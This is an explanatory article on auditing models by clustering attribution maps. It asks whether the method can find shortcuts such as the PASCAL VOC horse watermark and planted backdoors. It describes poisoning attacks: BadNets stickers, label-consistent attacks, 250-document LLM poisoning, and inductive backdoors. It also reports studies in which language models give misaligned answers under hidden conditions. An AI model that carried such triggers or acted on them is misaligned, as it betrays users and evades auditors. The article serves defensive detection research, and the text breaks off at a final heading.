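# Can clustering a model's explanations across a dataset find planted backdoors and hidden conditional behaviours?

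## Shortcuts, backdoors and explanations of a model's decisions

Attribution clustering is a method for auditing machine-learning models. An auditor runs a trained model on many inputs and scores how much each part of each input contributed to the model's output. The auditor then groups inputs with similar patterns of scores, so that each group represents one way the model reaches its answers. Researchers developed the method to find shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but aren't what the task is about. It might also find backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when a chosen signal is present. Shortcuts and backdoors are similar, but they leave different traces in the training data, and a detection method that works on one can fail on the other. Most of the direct evidence concerns image classifiers, models that assign each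 picture to a class from a fixed list.

### The watermark on the horses

The best-known shortcut comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public computer-vision benchmark of 9,963 photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an older type of classifier, which condenses many small patches of an image into a statistical summary called a Fisher vector. On certain horse photographs, most of the evidence for the label "horse" lay in the lower left corner, where a small line of text credited the picture's source. About one-fifth of the horse photographs carried such a source tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting the tag out of a horse photograph weakened the classifier's decision considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

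The test scores did not reveal that the Fisher-vector model relied on the tag, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and had the same flaw. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), in which the same group first reported the tag, gives each class's average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks true members of a class above everything else). On horses, the Fisher-vector model scored 80.45%, and a deep neural network, whose decisions rested on the animal itself, scored 81.60%. On sheep, the Fisher-vector model scored 49.58% and the network 74.04%, so the tag may have raised the Fisher-vector model's horse score considerably.

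Shortcuts of this kind are also called Clever Hans artifacts. Hans was a Berlin horse who seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) recounts how a 1907 investigation showed that he was reading his examiner's body language. Such artifacts are common. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists medical-imaging models that pick up hospital identifiers and language models that pick up patterns in the prompt.

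### The sticker on the stop sign

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a model. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted one in a traffic-sign detector trained on 8,612 images of American roads. They copied pictures of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, changed the label to "speed limit" and put the altered copies into the training set. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary pictures its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies, so a buyer who tested it only on clean images would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

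The yellow square is the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor, and "speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants. Poisoning means putting altered examples into the training data, and the poisoning rate is the share of examples the attacker altered. Some papers report that share for the whole training set and others for the target class alone, which can change the number tenfold. A backdoor is one kind of hidden conditional behaviour, which is any planted behaviour that depends on a condition ordinary testing does not meet. In language models, such behaviour is usually called sleeper behaviour.

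### What the training data contain

Anders and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from backdoors by whether the other features in a picture also support its label. The source tag appears on pictures of horses, where a mane, four legs and often a rider also support the label "horse", so a model could ignore the tag and still be right. The yellow square appears on pictures of stop signs labelled "speed limit". Everything else in these pictures supports "stop", so a network can fit these examples only if the square outweighs all the other features. They conclude that a shortcut usually influences the model much less than a backdoor trigger does, and is harder to detect.

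Relabelling makes poisoned images easier to spot, because a stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks wrong to anyone who opens the file. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed that a simple filter can find such images. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and used it to rank the training set by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, which were plainly mislabelled.

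An attacker can avoid this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. Turner and colleagues call this a label-consistent attack. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls it "clean-label" and calls attacks that change the labels "dirty-label". The simplest label-consistent attack hardly works. When Turner and colleagues put a trigger on a quarter of the images in a target class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes they tried. The network could already recognise the images from their ordinary content, so it could fit the training labels without learning the trigger. The horse photographs fit this account, since the deep network could recognise horses and made little use of the tag, while the weaker Fisher-vector model relied on it.

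An attacker can make the network rely on the trigger by making the rest of the image harder to classify. Turner and colleagues changed the pixels slightly before adding the trigger, either by blending the image towards another class or by computing the small change that most increases the error of a second, already trained network. A picture of a bird still looks like a bird to a person and is still labelled "bird", but it is hard for the network to classify from its content, so the network relies on the trigger instead. With the computed changes, 75 poisoned images per target class (1.5% of that class, or 0.15% of the whole training set) were enough for the attack to succeed more than 50% of the time on half of the classes. The network's error on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout training, which is good evidence that it had learned the trigger instead of the content.

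Label-consistent attacks therefore share features with both the horse watermark and the stop-sign sticker. The trigger appears on correctly labelled images of a single class, as a shortcut does, but an attacker chose it and arranged for the network to depend on it. In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) treat label-consistent attacks and Clever Hans artifacts as conceptually the same, differing only in intent.

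An audit can show that a feature is decisive for a model's output, but the data may not show whether anyone planted that feature. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, a trigger can't be distinguished from a feature that was already there. One of its examples is deer antlers in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Adding antlers to a picture of something else makes models more likely to classify it as a deer, even though nobody poisoned the data. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes similar "natural backdoors" in models that analyse program code, where certain tokens sway the output because the model learned to rely on them from clean but biased data.

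### Tracing a decision back to the input

An auditor can see which feature a model used on a given input by computing an attribution map, also called a heatmap, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The horse study used one of several techniques for computing these maps, layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

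A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The last layer gives a score for each class. Relevance propagation starts from the score of one class and works backwards. Each neuron divides the relevance it has received among its inputs, in proportion to what each of them contributed to its sum:

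$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, $a_i$ is the value arriving from input $i$, $w_{ik}$ is the weight on that connection, and the sum runs over all inputs of the neuron. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from each. Each neuron's shares add up to its own relevance, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores sum to the class score at the top.

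A single neuron with two inputs can illustrate the arithmetic. Its output is the score for "horse". One input measures how strongly a source tag is present and has weight 4. The other measures how strongly a horse shape is present and has weight 0.5. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and outputs the sum unchanged if it is positive. Photograph A has a tag and a faint horse, and photograph B has no tag and a very clear horse.

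| | Tag input | Horse input | Output | Relevance of tag | Relevance of horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 1 | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 × 4/5 = 4 | 5 × 1/5 = 1 |
| Photograph B | 0 | 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 × 0/5 = 0 | 5 × 5/5 = 5 |

Both photographs get a score of 5, but in A's map most of the relevance falls on the tag, while in B's all of it falls on the horse. If the neuron were deeper in a network and received a relevance of 10 from above, A's shares would be 8 for the tag and 2 for the horse. Relevance can also be negative. If the weight on the horse input were −0.5, A's contributions would be 4 and −1, and the output would be 3. The relevances would equal the contributions, with the minus sign marking evidence against the class.

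The rule needs an adjustment where contributions cancel and the denominator comes close to zero, and it has several variants that make one. Anders and colleagues use one variant near the output, another in the middle layers and a third near the pixels. Two auditors who choose different variants can therefore get somewhat different attribution maps for the same decision.

### Activations

A network's activations, or internal representation, are the values it computes on the way to its answer. For one input, the activations in one layer form a list with one number per neuron, called the activation vector. Some methods cluster these vectors instead of attribution maps.

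An activation vector contains the values a network computed from the input, while an attribution map shows which parts of the input counted towards a particular class. The vector is the same whichever class the auditor asks about, and its entries need not correspond to places in the picture. In the example above, the neuron's activation is 5 for both photographs, and only the maps differ. But real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so a tag or a trigger will often change some of the activations too. Gu and colleagues examined the last layer that extracts visual features in one of their traffic-sign networks, and found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

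### Measuring detection

Researchers who test a detector plant the poisoned examples themselves, so they can count its hits and mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Many detectors give each example a suspicion score. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is then the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The attack success rate measures how well the backdoor works, as the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. For a classifier, this is usually the share of triggered test images from other classes that it assigns to the target class.

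A detector with a low false positive rate can still raise many false alarms when poison is rare. In a set of 10,000 images of which 100 are poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 90 poisoned images and 495 clean ones.

Anders and colleagues compared a shortcut and a backdoor made from the same mark, a grey patch of three by three pixels, in CIFAR-10. For the shortcut, they put the patch on 25% of the airplane images. For the backdoor, they put it on 10% of all images and relabelled those as airplanes. They then applied Spectral Signatures, which scores each example by how far its activation vector lies from the class average along the direction in which the class varies most. It detected the backdoor perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but scored barely above 0.5 on the shortcut. They attribute this to the method picking out odd images in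 a class, such as a frog among airplanes, rather than the patch itself. This explanation is convincing, but the comparison was slightly uneven, since the backdoor involved about 5,000 images and the shortcut 1,250. Both networks were also weak, with accuracy below 50% on clean images.

### Why clustering might find a trigger

Attribution clustering began with the harder of these two cases. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied their version, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), to the horse photographs and separated four strategies the model used to answer "horse", two of which were to detect the source tag. The question is whether the same approach finds a planted trigger that the auditor has never seen.

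There is good reason to expect that clustering explanations can find backdoors. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) observes that a poisoned network gives triggered images and ordinary images of the target class the same label for different reasons. It classifies an ordinary speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but it gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because of the sticker together with the features of a stop sign. The trigger therefore creates a separate decision strategy, and attribution clustering groups images by decision strategy. If the relevance on triggered signs is concentrated on the sticker, their maps should look more like one another than like the maps of real speed-limit signs. This idea has been tested less than one might expect. *Bridging Distribution Shift and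 AI Safety* (2025) counts only a few studies that treat backdoors as a kind of spurious correlation, a broader family that includes shortcuts, and suggests that methods made for either problem could be used for the other.

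## What the auditor's data must contain

Attribution clustering can expose a trigger only if some of the inputs the auditor analyses contain it. A feature absent from an input gets no relevance, however heavily the model weights it, so even a million horse photographs without source tags would produce no map showing that the model uses tags. Activations have the same limit, because neurons that respond only to a trigger stay inactive without it.

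Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, say the main limitation of methods that explain one decision at a time is that they are poor at finding behaviour nobody has explored. Pooling thousands of explanations helps only if some of them cover inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour. How likely that is depends on what the auditor can access. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) distinguishes between defenders who hold the training set, those who watch a model's inputs while it is in use, and those who have the trained model but not its training data.

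### The auditor holds the training set

Clustering is best placed to find a backdoor when the auditor has the training set. An attacker who plants a backdoor by ordinary poisoning has to put triggered examples into that set, so an auditor who analyses the whole set will run the model on all of them. The auditor can then delete a suspicious group and retrain. However, any example might be poisoned, and *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls it a strong assumption that a separate collection of clean examples is available in this situation. Clustering doesn't need such a collection, because it compares the examples with each other.

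The auditor needs the data the model learned from. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers from language models, points out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and people who inspect an openly released model often never had the data.

### The auditor watches live inputs

A deployed model receives triggered inputs when the attacker uses the backdoor. An auditor who records the inputs can cluster the model's explanations for them, even without the training data. The true labels are usually unknown, so the auditor would have to group inputs by the model's answer, which would put triggered inputs in the same group as ordinary members of the target class. But triggered inputs can form a cluster only after several similar ones have arrived, and an attacker may need the backdoor only once.

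Other methods test each input separately. STRIP blends the incoming image with many ordinary images and examines the model's predictions for the blends (*Model X-ray*, 2024). If the prediction hardly changes, something in the image is probably overriding everything else. Other methods model the activations of clean examples and flag any input that lies far from them (*MM-BD*, 2022). *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, notes that defences running alongside a model often face time limits, while offline ones do not. Clustering thousands of attribution maps is slow, so it suits a periodic review of the log better than screening inputs as they arrive.

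### The auditor has only the model and clean data

Someone who buys or downloads a model usually has only the model and a modest collection of clean examples. Clustering explanations of those examples can reveal shortcuts, because a feature like the source tag occurs in ordinary data, but not a backdoor whose trigger is absent from all of them. To find such a backdoor, the auditor first has to find a way to produce inputs that contain the trigger.

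Neural Cleanse, which *Model X-ray* describes as the first detector for this situation, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For each class, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign images from other classes to that class, and it flags any class whose pattern is abnormally small. *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses a reconstructed pattern to recognise triggered images when they arrive and to infer which class they came from. An auditor could also paste the pattern onto clean images and cluster the results, though most of the detection would already have happened during the reconstruction.

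Triggers are harder to reconstruct in language models. In *ToxScreen*, three gradient-based prompt optimisation methods never recovered the planted trigger. They converged instead on generic strings that made the model comply with harmful requests. Ranking a list of candidate strings by how often each one set off the behaviour did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but this method can only find a trigger that is on the list.

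Bykov and colleagues' method needs no data. For each neuron in a layer, they generate artificial images that activate it as strongly as possible, then look for neurons whose images are unlike those of the others. In popular vision models, these outlying neurons often responded to unwanted features such as watermarks. Because the method compares neurons rather than decisions, it can flag a neuron that detects something strange without showing which of the model's answers depend on it.

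### Converting poisoning rates

An auditor should be able to use a poisoning rate to estimate how many triggered examples to expect, but papers divide by different totals. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 150 images in a training set of 50,000 and relabels them as airplanes. If the images come from other classes and the airplane class had 5,000 images, it now has 5,150. The poison makes up 150/50,000 = 0.3% of the training set and 150/5,150, or about 2.9%, of the target class. If the attacker had instead added the trigger to 150 airplanes and kept their labels, the two figures would be 0.3% and 3%.

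The gap grows with the number of classes. For $C$ classes of equal size and a rate $p$ of the whole training set, the share of the target class is

$$\frac{pC}{1+pC} \ \text{ for relabelled images,} \qquad pC \ \text{ for a label-consistent attack.}$$

With 100 classes of 500 images, the same 150 relabelled images are still 0.3% of the whole set but 23% of the target class. An auditor who clusters one class at a time, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses, should look at the share of the class. The absolute number matters too, because clustering methods can't separate very small groups.

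Sometimes the total is unclear even within one paper. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* defines the attacker's budget as a share of the whole training set and lists a label-consistent attack at 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 training images. If all the poison went into one target class, every image in that class would be poisoned. But the network classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, as in the other experiments, which would be surprising if it had never seen a clean example of one class. The 10% may be a share of the target class, or 1% of the whole set, or the poison may have been spread over several classes.

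### 250 documents

Papers on language models often give the poisoning rate as a share of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this share can be a poor guide to whether an attack works. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with an excerpt from an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

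The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set), even when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

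Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that a backdoor planted in the initial training text can survive clean later training, with a success rate that rises with model size. The constant number does not hold for every attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the success of a subtler kind of poisoning depended on the percentage of poisoned examples.

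Where the constant number does hold, the group an auditor is looking for doesn't shrink as models grow, but sampling becomes almost useless. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on 260 billion tokens. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens on average, the training text would contain roughly 155 million documents, and a random sample of a million would include one or two poisoned ones. To collect 50 of them, the auditor would have to compute explanations for about 31 million documents. The auditor also can't narrow the search by class, because this text has no labels. Fine-tuning sets are a much more realistic target, because an auditor could analyse every example in a set of 100,000.

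### Behaviour that no training example shows

So far the training set has contained examples that pair the trigger with the planted behaviour. Researchers have recently produced conditional behaviours without such examples by relying on how models generalise. Backdoors made this way are called inductive backdoors, a term from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues.

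Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) show most directly, in *Winter Soldier*, that the pairing can be missing from the training data. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of unusual token sequences, and calculated how training on that pair would change a model's weights. They then searched for other texts that would change the weights in nearly the same direction, and added only those texts to the training data. With less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned, models trained from scratch ranked the secret response among the most likely continuations of the secret prompt. The technique is meant for dataset owners who want to prove that someone used their data, and it requires knowledge of the model's architecture. Even so, an auditor who explained the model's behaviour on every training document would never run it on the secret prompt.

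Such behaviour can also arise by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned, and when a user claimed to be bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were, although the training data had paired fish with poison only in recipes. In another experiment, they trained a model on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned under standard testing, but 22.3% were when they instructed it to format its answer as Python code.

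Clustering the training data might well separate the fish recipes, and an auditor who read a few would notice the poison. But the cluster would not show that the model had become unreliable on maritime subjects generally. In other training sets, an auditor would find even less to notice. Draganov and colleagues filtered out explicit mentions of both the trigger and the behaviour's target, and models trained on the remaining text still favoured the target more often when the trigger was present. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context, yet training on them raised several models' rate of misaligned answers about gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

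To find such behaviour, the auditor has to analyse new prompts instead of the training examples, and at least some of the prompts must meet the condition. Dubiński and colleagues think someone who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess the condition. Some of their triggers were very hard to predict. For example, they trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. After training, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also led some of the models to say they were Hitler.

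### Whether a trigger differs from a natural feature

An auditor whose data include every triggered example still has to decide which feature is the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* reaches its conclusion, that the data alone can't settle this, in five steps:

1. A feature is any property that an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears. By this definition, every trigger is a feature.
2. An attacker can use a trigger that also occurs naturally. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and kept the label "cat". After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the network's answer towards "cat".
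3. Features in data that nobody has altered can work in the same way. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball".
4. Statisticians can identify planted data points when they know how the genuine data are distributed, for example that they roughly follow a bell curve. Nobody has such a description for photographs.
5. A dataset in which an attacker planted cats in hats could therefore look just like one in which they turned up by chance, and a detector that sees only the data has no basis for treating the two differently.

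Every detector therefore assumes something, and an attacker can try to break the assumption. Neural Cleanse looks for a small trigger, for instance, and a hat is not small. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples that have a certain feature, after training on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The output here measures how firmly the model prefers the label given in the data. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more such example:

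$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A backdoor works only if the output on triggered examples is low when the training set contains no poison and high when it contains all the poison, so the trigger's strength must be large somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger.

To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, usually half. They estimated how much including each training example raised the output on every other example, then searched for groups whose members strongly raised one another's outputs. Each search started from a random group and swapped examples in and out as long as the total effect increased. After thousands of searches, they scored each example by how often it ended up in the final group, removed the top 10% and trained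 a new network on the rest.

They tested this on eight poisoned datasets, four with relabelled images and four with label-consistent attacks. The scores separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96. In one experiment, with 1.5% of the images poisoned and relabelled, the original network classified only 19.9% of triggered test images correctly, and the retrained one 85.1%. When the examples that activation clustering flagged were removed instead, the network classified 19.7% correctly. In all eight experiments, the retrained network did almost as well on triggered images as on clean ones, but accuracy on clean images fell by roughly two to three percentage points.

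These are strong results, but the assumption failed at first in one experiment, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of the training set contained so much poison that a little more made no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Training on random 30% portions fixed this. The researchers noticed the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned, which an auditor would not know. Training 100,000 networks is also infeasible for a large model. And the method flags the strongest feature in any dataset, even an unpoisoned one, so the auditor still has to work out whether someone planted it.

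## How to cluster explanations across a dataset

SpRAy, the method that separated the four strategies behind the label "horse", turns the attribution maps of one class into a graph and counts the groups in it. The auditor analyses one class at a time. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) points out that maps from several classes analysed together may group by class, which would hide the different strategies within each class.

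### From attribution maps to a graph

The auditor computes an attribution map for every image of the class, always explaining that class's score. The auditor can then shrink the maps. Anders and colleagues give 20 by 20 cells as a possible size, which reduces the map of a typical 224 by 224 pixel image from 50,176 scores to 400. Smaller maps are faster to compare, and two watermarks a few pixels apart usually fall into the same cell. However, a small trigger may share a cell with part of the object beside it.

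An attribution map has separate scores for the red, green and blue values of each pixel, so the auditor also has to decide whether to add them up. Researchers often do, as Pahde and colleagues did for their medical images. Anders and colleagues kept the scores separate in a test where the shortcut was a colour, since adding them up could have removed the difference they were looking for. An auditor who doesn't know what the trigger looks like might try both.

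The next step is to measure how far apart the maps are. The simplest choice is the Euclidean distance, which compares two maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ cell by cell:

$$d(h_i,h_j)=\sqrt{\sum_p (h_{ip}-h_{jp})^2}$$

The auditor then links each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours. A link has full weight if each map is among the other's nearest neighbours, and half weight if this holds in only one direction:

$$a_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are each among the other's } k \text{ nearest}\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if this holds in one direction only}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

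Some versions also make links between similar maps heavier. Either way, the graph keeps only the short distances. Two maps that differ a lot can still belong to the same group if a chain of similar maps connects them. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not say why they chose this kind of clustering. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, suggest that one reason may be its ability to find groups of irregular shape, which simpler methods such as k-means tend to cut up. (K-means assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.)

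### Counting the groups

Let $d_i$ be the total weight of the links of map $i$, and let $D$ be the matrix with these totals on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The normalised graph Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

where $A$ contains the link weights $a_{ij}$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of $L$ lie between 0 and 2, and the number of zeros among them equals the number of groups with no links between them. To see why, give each map a number $v_i$ and write out

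$$v^{\top} L v = \frac12 \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\left(\frac{v_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{v_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right)^2$$

This sum is zero only if $v_i/\sqrt{d_i}$ is equal for any two linked maps, and therefore constant within each separate group. The value can differ between groups, so each group contributes one independent solution and one zero eigenvalue.

Suppose that an auditor has six maps. Four show relevance on a horse and have full links to one another, and two show relevance on a source tag and have a full link to each other. Each of the four horse maps has a total link weight of 3, so the entries of $L$ between them are −1/3, and this block has the eigenvalues 0, 4/3, 4/3 and 4/3. The entry between the two tag maps is −1, and their block has the eigenvalues 0 and 2. In ascending order, the six eigenvalues are

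$$0,\quad 0,\quad \tfrac43,\quad \tfrac43,\quad \tfrac43,\quad 2$$

There are two zeros, and hence two clusters.

In real data, a few stray links usually join the groups, so eigenvalues that would have been zero become small positive numbers. The auditor therefore looks for the eigengap, the largest jump in the sorted list, and takes the number of eigenvalues before it as the number of clusters. In the example, the largest jump is from 0 to 4/3, after the second eigenvalue.

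To assign each map to a cluster, the auditor puts the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues side by side as the columns of a table, called the spectral embedding. Each row gives the coordinates of one map. In the example, all four horse maps have the coordinates (0.5, 0) and both tag maps have (0, 0.71), so any clustering algorithm can separate them. With real data, maps in the same group have similar but not identical coordinates, so the auditor has to choose an algorithm such as k-means.

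In the last step, the auditor plots the attribution maps as points in two dimensions, using a technique such as t-SNE or UMAP that tries to keep close neighbours together, and examines some images and attribution maps from each cluster. The original method computed the plot from the link weights, but Anders and colleagues use the spectral embedding so that the groups in the plot match the cluster labels more closely.

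### The smallest group that can stand apart

No single value of $k$ would produce the graph in the example. With $k=3$, each horse map can link to the other three, but there is only one other tag map for each tag map to link to, so its other two links must go to horse maps.

The same is true at any scale. A map can't be its own neighbour, so in a group of $m$ maps each member has at most $m-1$ neighbours inside the group. If $m-1$ is smaller than $k$, every member must link to something outside. A group can therefore stand fully apart only if

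$$m \ge k+1$$

Anders and colleagues linked each image to its $k=10$ nearest neighbours in ImageNet classes of 1,300 images. If a trigger appears in fewer than 11 images of a class (0.85%), each of those images must link to at least one clean image, however distinctive the trigger's attribution maps are.

These forced links don't necessarily hide the group. Suppose that in the six-map example, with $k=3$, both tag maps choose the same two horse maps as their remaining neighbours. The horse maps are closer to one another than to the tags, so these links run in one direction and have half weight. The eigenvalues become approximately

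$$0,\quad 0.55,\quad 1.25,\quad 1.33,\quad 1.37,\quad 1.50$$

The second zero has risen to 0.55. The largest jump still comes after the second eigenvalue, but it has shrunk from 1.33 to 0.70.

For other values, assume that the triggered maps are one another's nearest neighbours and that no clean map has a triggered one among its own. Each triggered map then has $m-1$ full links inside the group and $k+1-m$ half links to clean maps. The share of its link weight that leaves the group is

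$$\frac{k+1-m}{k+m-1}$$

| Triggered images, with k = 10 | Links to clean images, per triggered image | Share of link weight leaving the group |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 6 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 | 82% |

In a large class, the second-smallest eigenvalue can exceed this share only slightly. A group of ten therefore stands out almost as much as a group of eleven, while a pair hardly stands out at all. The clean images of a real class also form looser groups, such as horses with riders and horses in fields, and these produce small eigenvalues too. A triggered group of five or eight images could easily go unnoticed among them.

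Even eleven triggered images may not form a separate group, because some of their maps may be closer to clean maps than to one another. The auditor can lower the limit by choosing a smaller $k$, but the clean images then tend to split into many small groups, each of which the auditor must inspect. With $k=10$, the limit is well below the roughly 75 images per target class that Turner and colleagues needed for their label-consistent attack.

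### Ranking the classes

A person can read the eigenvalues for all 20 classes of PASCAL VOC by hand, but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Anders and colleagues therefore added a separability score, which ranks classes by how clearly their attribution maps fall into clusters. The score uses Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them.

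Let $x_i$ be the position of map $i$ in the spectral embedding, $\mu_c$ the mean position of cluster $c$, and $\mu$ the mean of all maps. The two kinds of spread are

$$S^{(w)}=\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}(x_i-\mu_c)(x_i-\mu_c)^{\top},\qquad S^{(b)}=\sum_{c}(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^{\top}$$

The analysis finds the direction $u$ along which the clusters are most distinct, and the separability of the clustering is the ratio of the two spreads along it:

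$$R=\max_u \frac{u^{\top}S^{(b)}u}{u^{\top}S^{(w)}u}$$

Since the right number of clusters is unknown, the auditor repeats this with different numbers of clusters, for example 2 to 32. The class's score, $\tau$, is the average of the results.

For example, suppose four maps lie on a line at 0, 1, 9 and 10, with the first two in one cluster and the last two in another. The spread within the clusters is 1 and the spread between them is 40.5, so the ratio is 40.5. If the maps lie at 0, 4, 6 and 10 instead, the spread within the clusters is 16, the spread between them is 18, and the ratio is only about 1.1.

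A high score means that the model reaches the same label in clearly different ways, all of which may be valid. High scores were a good sign of shortcuts on ImageNet, but some classes with low scores had shortcuts too.

### Coloured digits

Anders and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where they could control the shortcut. They made ten versions of the data, and in each one they gave every image of one chosen digit a 20% chance of appearing in a distinctive colour, while everything else stayed white. They trained a small network on each version. To measure how much each network relied on the colour, they coloured all the images in a validation set (images held back from training) and recorded how often the network still classified the digits correctly. They then applied SpRAy with $k=4$, split the maps of the affected digit into two clusters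 and computed the separability score.

For six of the ten digits (0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9), the coloured and white images were at opposite ends of the embedding, and the separability score was high. For all of these except 1, accuracy was below 30% on fully coloured images, compared with 98–99% on clean ones, so the network relied heavily on colour. Digit 1 also split clearly, even though colour reduced its accuracy much less.

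For digits 2 and 4, the network had hardly learned the colour, and the maps did not separate. The coloured images looked just as different from the white ones as in the other versions, so SpRAy would have separated them here too if it had simply sorted the images by appearance.

The score missed the shortcut for digit 8. The network often classified coloured images of other digits as 8, so it had learned the shortcut, but the score was close to zero. An auditor who relied on the score would have passed this model.

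The experiment resembles a label-consistent attack, but a large share of the class (20%) was poisoned, and the auditors knew there were exactly two groups to find. It is good evidence that clustering can expose a strong, simple planted feature, but only weakly supports the same conclusion for rarer or subtler ones.

### Triggers that move

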